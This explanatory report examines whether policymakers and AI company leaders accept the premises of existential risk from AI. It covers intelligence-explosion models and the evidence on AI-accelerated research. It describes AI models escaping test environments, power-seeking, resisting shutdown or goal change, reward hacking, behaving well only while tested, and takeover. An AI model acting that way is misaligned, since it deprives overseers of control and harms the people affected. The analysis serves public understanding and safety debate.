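# How far policymakers and AI company leaders hold existential-risk premises about advanced AI

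## The five premises and how they reached public life

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable AI systems will cause human extinction or some other drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For half a century, few people besides some mathematicians and philosophers discussed the idea, but by late 2026 chief executives and senators were discussing it in public. It is hard to establish how much of it they believe, partly because "AI risk" covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject another.

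### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at those tasks. Definitions vary, sometimes within a single campaign. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a petition called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The petition describes superintelligence as AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". An AI could meet the second definition well before the first, so two people who seem to disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may only be defining it differently.

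Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot regain it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. People had good reason to worry about these escapes, but the companies could still intervene afterwards. Loss of control in the full sense is permanent, so it counts as an existential risk even if everyone survives it.

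People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), their personal probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The number is close to meaningless unless it comes with an outcome and a time span. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the figure at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess".

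### The five premises

The full case for alarm needs all of these:

1. Arrival: AGI or superintelligence is likely within years or a couple of decades.
2. Speed: once AI does AI research, the step from human level to superintelligence could take months or a few years.
3. Concealment: that step could happen without the public, governments or even the developers noticing in time.
4. Control: with present methods such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and people may be unable to correct them.
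5. Catastrophe: losing control could mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

An official who expects AGI by 2030 and fears only that China will get it first holds the arrival premise and maybe the speed premise, but neither of the last two. That official would naturally want to go faster. An official with the same forecast who also accepts the control premise has reason to slow down, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot steer.

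*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national power, describes losing control as "highly likely and the default" if people let AI improve AI at full speed. It also considers an outcome in which this process produces a superintelligence and gives someone a "strategic monopoly". A reader could take the warning about monopoly seriously and overlook the one about losing control.

Someone can expect people to lose control of advanced AI and yet be less sure that catastrophe would follow. Paul Christiano once led alignment at OpenAI, the work of making an AI's goals match the ones its makers intend. In September 2026, the week he joined the company's board, he wrote that unless alignment methods become sturdier before superintelligence is built, he expects people to "permanently lose control of it". In his next sentence, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*,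 he wrote only that "most people could die" in that case.

### From Good to Bostrom

The speed premise goes back at least to *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined having a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, leading either to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

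Six years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People still use the phrase for any feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

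Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He says the first one would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" for people to keep it under control. The technology site Gizmodo includes this condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits it. Good therefore accepted the premise about speed outright, treated control as a design requirement, and thought humanity should hurry to build the machine.

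Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned much the same material into a warning in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, described its subject as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Bostrom thought human-level AI might come within years, later in the century, or not for centuries. He argued that superintelligence would probably follow it surprisingly quickly and that people would find superintelligence very difficult to control. He also argued that almost any final goal would give such a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom thus accepted the premises about speed, control and catastrophe without committing to the one about arrival, which is more or less the reverse of the position of the official who worries about China.

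The book found influential readers. In August 2014, Elon Musk agreed with it that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. It also reached Jacob Coxon, later a researcher, while he was at an elite Oxford preparatory school, according to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026).

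### One sentence in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument moved from books to petitions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the major companies paused. Musk, the letter's most prominent signer, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to O'Brien (2025) in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

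On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. The three signatories who made news were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who each headed a company building the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, three winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), writers of standard AI textbooks, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics,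 climate and nuclear technology. According to the release, leaders from Meta had not signed.

Few of the prominent signatories are politicians. They include Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

The signers committed themselves to less than the headlines suggested. The sentence they signed has no date in it, so a signer could think AGI is a century away. It also gives no probability and makes no claim about speed or secrecy. It does not specify that AI has escaped human control, since a person could also cause extinction by using AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. A signature shows that someone took some version of the catastrophe premise seriously enough to sign. Doing so publicly is notable for a chief executive whose company sells AI, but it is weak evidence about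 the other four premises. It is weaker still as evidence about conduct, because the statement contains no request for specific action.

### A call for prohibition in 2025

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both statements, told reporters that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That distinction is fair, but a prohibition that depends on scientific consensus could last a very long time.

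The coalition was broad, but in a different way from 2023. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, signed again. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, from the American right, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti; former Irish President Mary Robinson; and Prince Harry and Meghan. O'Brien also lists several British and European parliamentarians. By late July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

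Company heads had signed the 2023 statement, which named a danger but no remedy. The 2025 statement named a remedy, and its signers included admirals, pastors and broadcasters, but Hardin names no heads of the big AI companies among them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. He said he sympathized with them because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom".

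The 71,390 signers should not all be counted as believers in extinction risk, though. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security before "even potential human extinction", and a signer could care about any of these. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, explaining his signature, objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies". Those are real complaints, but they are not the catastrophe premise. Concealment appears in neither statement.

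### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and "express fear privately". If so, their public statements may understate their concern.

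Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, agreed. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

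Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years off, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Within days, this difference was missing from some retellings. For example, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a widely sourced blog post on the affair, gives Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade".

As evidence about company leaders, the posts are insider testimony, some of it hearsay about unnamed colleagues. Critics said that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors incumbents. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, so the same defense doesn't apply to them, although telling customers that the company has no plan for controlling its product would be a strange way to market it. Amodei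 responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and paddo notes that he published a plan to keep building.

The posts had passed 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by September 13. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and a better argument does not explain a gap that large. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier exits or mass statements on the same theme since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. Americans had turned against data centers and the electricity bills that come with them, and people already angry at the industry were ready to hear the worst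 about it. People also find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The view count is therefore good evidence of public attention but not of whether Coxon was right.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty.

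### Whose beliefs matter

A few groups hold most of the power to act on these premises. In the United States, they are members of Congress, national-security officials and the White House. Abroad, they are the governments of Britain, the European Union and China. The United Nations gives governments a place to bargain. The last group is the leaders of the frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable general models.

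The company leaders belong on that list because few rules bind them. JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, in September 2026 that the only American protections were "completely voluntary", with no federal safety standards and no agency able to investigate a serious AI incident. Under those conditions, a company's caution depends largely on its chief executive's beliefs about controlling AI, within the limits set by competitors and investors. Legislators' beliefs matter because they decide whether the protections stay voluntary.

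It also matters which premise they believe. A legislator who accepts only the arrival premise has reason to fund chips, power plants and retraining. The speed premise is a reason to write the rules early, since there may be no time once the process starts. The concealment premise is a reason to put inspectors inside the companies and protect employees who report what they see. A prohibition like the one Sanders promised starts to look proportionate only to legislators who accept the control premise, and those who reject it will see the same bill as giving China an advantage.

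## Why advanced AI might escape control and end in catastrophe

The case for the control premise requires only an AI that is good at making plans and has a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. The AI need not be conscious or hate anyone, because loss of control is supposed to follow from how good planners behave.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful statement of the argument. He divided the argument into six steps, assigned a probability to each and multiplied the probabilities together. He cared less about the resulting number than about the reasons behind it, most of which predate the report.

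### Whether machines could surpass people

Some reasons for the arrival premise are physical. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and people can copy and edit software far more easily than brains. Carlsmith therefore thinks it very likely that artificial systems could reason and learn much better than people. These comparisons show that exceeding human ability is possible, but not how hard it is to do. He relied on his own forecast and colleagues' research to estimate the arrival date.

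His argument doesn't require superintelligence either, only AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The AI must also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will keep growing. But they point out that people have always become more powerful by using tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits performance on such tasks and people are already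 close to that limit.

They also expect the effects to take decades. Electric power hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group sees no reason why the best human performance so far should be exactly the limit of what is possible, since every previous record-holder has been beaten, and this seems right. It also argues that the boldest users matter more to the pace of adoption than the slowest institutions, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The study is weaker evidence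 than it looks, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI quickly but still makes the decision, which is what matters for control. The group's better example is the AI companies, which can immediately use a new model for their own research.

### Intelligence does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that an AI intelligent enough to run the world would not necessarily be wise enough to run it well. His orthogonality thesis states that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach, making paperclips, and calculating the digits of pi forever.

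The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under that definition, it is not very surprising that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. Some philosophers would object that a mind with enough understanding would discover moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. In Carlsmith's example, engineers build an AI to lose at chess and then make it smarter. It gets better at losing, but it doesn't conclude that it ought to win, even after it learns what people mean by "ought".

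The weak point of the orthogonality thesis is the phrase "in principle", because the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and engineers will build only some of them. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and he too set out to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice. So the thesis undercuts the assumption that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't show that anything will go wrong.

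### Why most goals make power useful

The second idea is that an AI can be dangerous even if its goal is harmless. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, illustrated this with a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot will try to prevent that. It will also try to keep anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would stop trying to win. More computers and more energy would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

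Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but most do, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

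Modest goals don't obviously avoid the problem. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recount them, as long as this didn't interfere with anything it valued more. But Bostrom qualified the thesis. An agent that can't get resources easily, or that has rivals about as strong as itself, may not find it worthwhile to seek more.

A mild version of this has turned up in experiments. Carlsmith describes a simulated game of hide and seek in which OpenAI rewarded one team of AIs only for staying hidden and the other only for finding them. Both teams learned to seize blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. OpenAI had not rewarded either team for touching the objects, but it had not tried to discourage this either, whereas a real developer would.

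Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known opponent of this reasoning. He holds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In a 2019 version of the argument, which Carlsmith cites, LeCun and Anthony Zador say that some humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI will not have that history. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the same point, joking that women are already an example of a highly advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer.

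Carlsmith replies that the argument relies on power being useful for reaching goals, whatever produced those goals, and not on human nature. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Their restraint depends a good deal on their circumstances, and a very capable AI's circumstances would be different.

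Carlsmith concedes that a stronger version of LeCun's objection might be correct. Developers can deliberately try to create AI that doesn't seek power, an effort that had no counterpart in evolution, and they may not find it very hard. In that case, the control premise depends on how well training works.

### What training can get wrong

Engineers train a modern AI by scoring its behavior and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common, rather than writing its goals line by line. This training can fail in two ways.

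The score used to train an AI can reward the wrong behavior. Carlsmith describes an AI that earned points in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, which human judges rated on grasping an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to them to be grasping it. Designers can easily fix such mistakes when the system is weak and they can see what it is doing. This gets harder as the system improves, because people want advanced AI to find solutions they would not have thought of, and they can't check in advance for tricks they don't foresee.

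A system can also learn the wrong goal when engineers reward the right result. Suppose engineers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. It would then score perfectly in training but fail once someone moved the arrow. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to care about sex and status, and invented birth control to have sex without reproducing.

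Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss the boat example but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that in the open-ended real world, an agent trained that way would be more useless than dangerous. They say companies give a system important work only after it has proved itself on less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some "as quickly as possible", its developers would immediately take it back to fix it.

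This answer works well for a machine that takes orders too literally, but less well for one that understands what people want and has a different goal. Such a system could behave well in every test because behaving well is how it gets released. Bostrom foresaw this with his pi calculator, which cooperates until it expects to produce more digits by not cooperating. To do this, the system would have to know when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability among the preconditions of the argument. Researchers call it situational awareness, meaning that the system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use.

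Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AIs to catch deception, limit what the system can access, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, which stop everything when a reading leaves the safe range. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts that they will work much beyond it. The group compares the problem to espionage, noting that the CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies.

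The evidence up to late 2026 partly supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that leading models had shown some deception. The escapes from testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are a problem for their view, because unsafe systems are supposed to fail harmlessly during testing. But Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

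### From lost control to catastrophe

An AI that seeks power may not get it. It may need money, computers, factories or human helpers, and it has to avoid notice while it collects them. Carlsmith also expects early failures to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as reactor accidents turned several countries against nuclear power. He sees three main ways these responses could fail. Capabilities might rise too fast for people to learn from early failures. Developers who spend money on safety might fall behind their competitors. And a system with long-range goals might behave well for years after its release, until a takeover was worth the risk.

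A system seeking power might kill people because they threatened its plans, but it could also become dominant largely by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that everyone wants. Carlsmith counts permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe either way. Someone could object that a world run by AI might be good, particularly if the AIs were conscious and happy. Carlsmith does not rule out that people should eventually share power with such AIs, but he wants people to choose this rather than have it forced on them by a machine they failed to control.

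One can also accept the catastrophe premise without the control premise. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

### Carlsmith's sum

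Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it coming true, and all cover the period up to 2070. The second column gives Carlsmith's own figures. The other two columns are for hypothetical readers who disagree with him only about steps 3 and 5, by 20 percentage points on each.

| Step | Carlsmith | More doubtful | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 65% |
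| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% | 60% |
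| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.3% | 11.6% |

The two readers agree on four of the six steps, and neither is close to certain about the other two, yet one's final risk estimate is nine times the other's. When Carlsmith used his own low and high guesses for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, about where the more worried reader stands, without giving new figures for the separate steps.

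Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, objects to this way of calculating, which he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps makes it look weaker. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI had just done a trillion dollars of damage that nobody could prevent, step 5 might look much more likely than it does now. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

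Carlsmith grants the last point and would add a percentage point or two for it. He answers the first with a three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, since he chose both sets of numbers and was trying to keep them consistent. He also worries that his estimate may be too high, because detailed stories about the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses this one with already believe it.

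Speed or concealment would make failures harder to correct, but neither is among the six steps of Carlsmith's argument, so someone who expects slow and visible progress can still accept it.

### Near-certain doom, and whether 5% is enough

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost surely end up with goals that leave no room for people. It would then win any conflict, and humanity would get no second try. In their view, steps 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's argument all become close to certain once someone builds a superintelligence. But they think people can still choose not to build one, so they dislike p(doom) as a single figure. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, they say that it lumps together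 people who think the world can't prevent a disaster and people who think it can but won't.

Other estimates quoted on the page show how much the wording matters. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" by then. Both figures are conditional on powerful AI being built, whereas Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that it never is. Assuming his first step holds raises his figure to about 8%, which is still far below Christiano's 46%, although the 46% covers more kinds of failure.

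Yudkowsky and Soares think such differences hardly matter for policy. They say even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the field. If they are right, Carlsmith's original estimate already supports drastic action, and a politician could favor it without thinking catastrophe is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the number itself. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project answers that a pandemic was speculative in much the same sense in early March 2020, and that people who are very unsure whether something is safe should not behave as if it were. That is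 a sound argument for caution, but it doesn't tell a government which precaution to take. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the same policy would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. Spreading the technology widely would have the opposite effects, so they doubt that a compromise between the two camps would work.

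## Why some expect superintelligence to arrive quickly or unseen

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by fixing the causes of accidents as they happen, which takes time. There may be too little time for that if the speed premise is right. If the concealment premise is right, the people who would need to act might not know that the time to act had begun.

### Good's argument as an equation

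Good argued that machines could design ever better machines, but he did not address how much harder each improvement would be than the one before. If the difficulty rises faster than the designers improve, the feedback loop continues but slows down.

Economists have growth models that make this precise, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply one to AI. A simple version is:

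dA/dt = c·A^(1−b)·R^a

Here A is the level of AI software, roughly how much capability a developer gets from a given number of chips, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI does all of it, so that R rises in proportion to A. The software's growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes less time if a exceeds b and more time if b exceeds a. In both cases in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

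| Doubling of the software level | Months if a−b = 0.5 | Months if a−b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 135 |

So a 32-fold improvement takes less than three years in one case and more than eleven in the other, although nobody could tell the two apart during the first year. If the equation always held, the faster case would fit infinitely many doublings into 41 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Davidson and Houlden therefore also consider how far software is from its physical limits, which determines how large an explosion could get.

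### What could slow the loop

Whether a exceeds b is an empirical question. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from measurements of past research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. However, their paper and Davidson and Houlden's both draw heavily on estimates from a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

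Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not produce more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplied research labor by ten and the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast.

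This greatly affects the growth model's results. Suppose a is 1 when labor and computing power grow together, and b is 0.5, which gives the faster case in the table. With computing power fixed, a falls to 0.55 and the first three doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months, which is steady growth rather than an explosion.

Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can test more ideas. In the equation, this raises *a* back toward 1. Their answer is convincing for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less so for ideas whose value appears only at full scale.

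Training a system from scratch also takes months, however clever its designers are, but developers can partly avoid this delay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so a company need not start again for every gain.

### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

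Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They thought progress up to 2030 might slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI sped up AI research. Nine months later there was evidence that this was happening at one company.

A small team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

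The estimate is fragile, since other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. He still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

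Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so readers have to take the 80% figure on trust.

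Tadepalli doesn't accept it, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Once he allows for this, AI's share falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is referring to the computing power researchers use for experiments. If he is right, the speed-up depends on chips as well as software, and a government could slow it by restricting chips.

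Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks people underestimate what a doubling means. Her calculation, in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on software. If better software alone doubled the pace of progress, the software itself would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
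2. Software research needs both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. This brings the figure to perhaps ten.

At a speed-up of ten, each researcher would in effect have ten days for every day that passed outside the company. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Their estimate is only modest support, since people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them. Her second step also assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, which Tadepalli doubts.

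### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year, 2027. The group included specific predictions so that it could check them later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that figure to about 75%.

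In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, the group brought its dates forward sharply.

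Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

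Their biggest reason is METR's assessment. They calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, an increase of 0.7, which is about 80% of METR's 0.9. They estimate that this puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive version of their own model.

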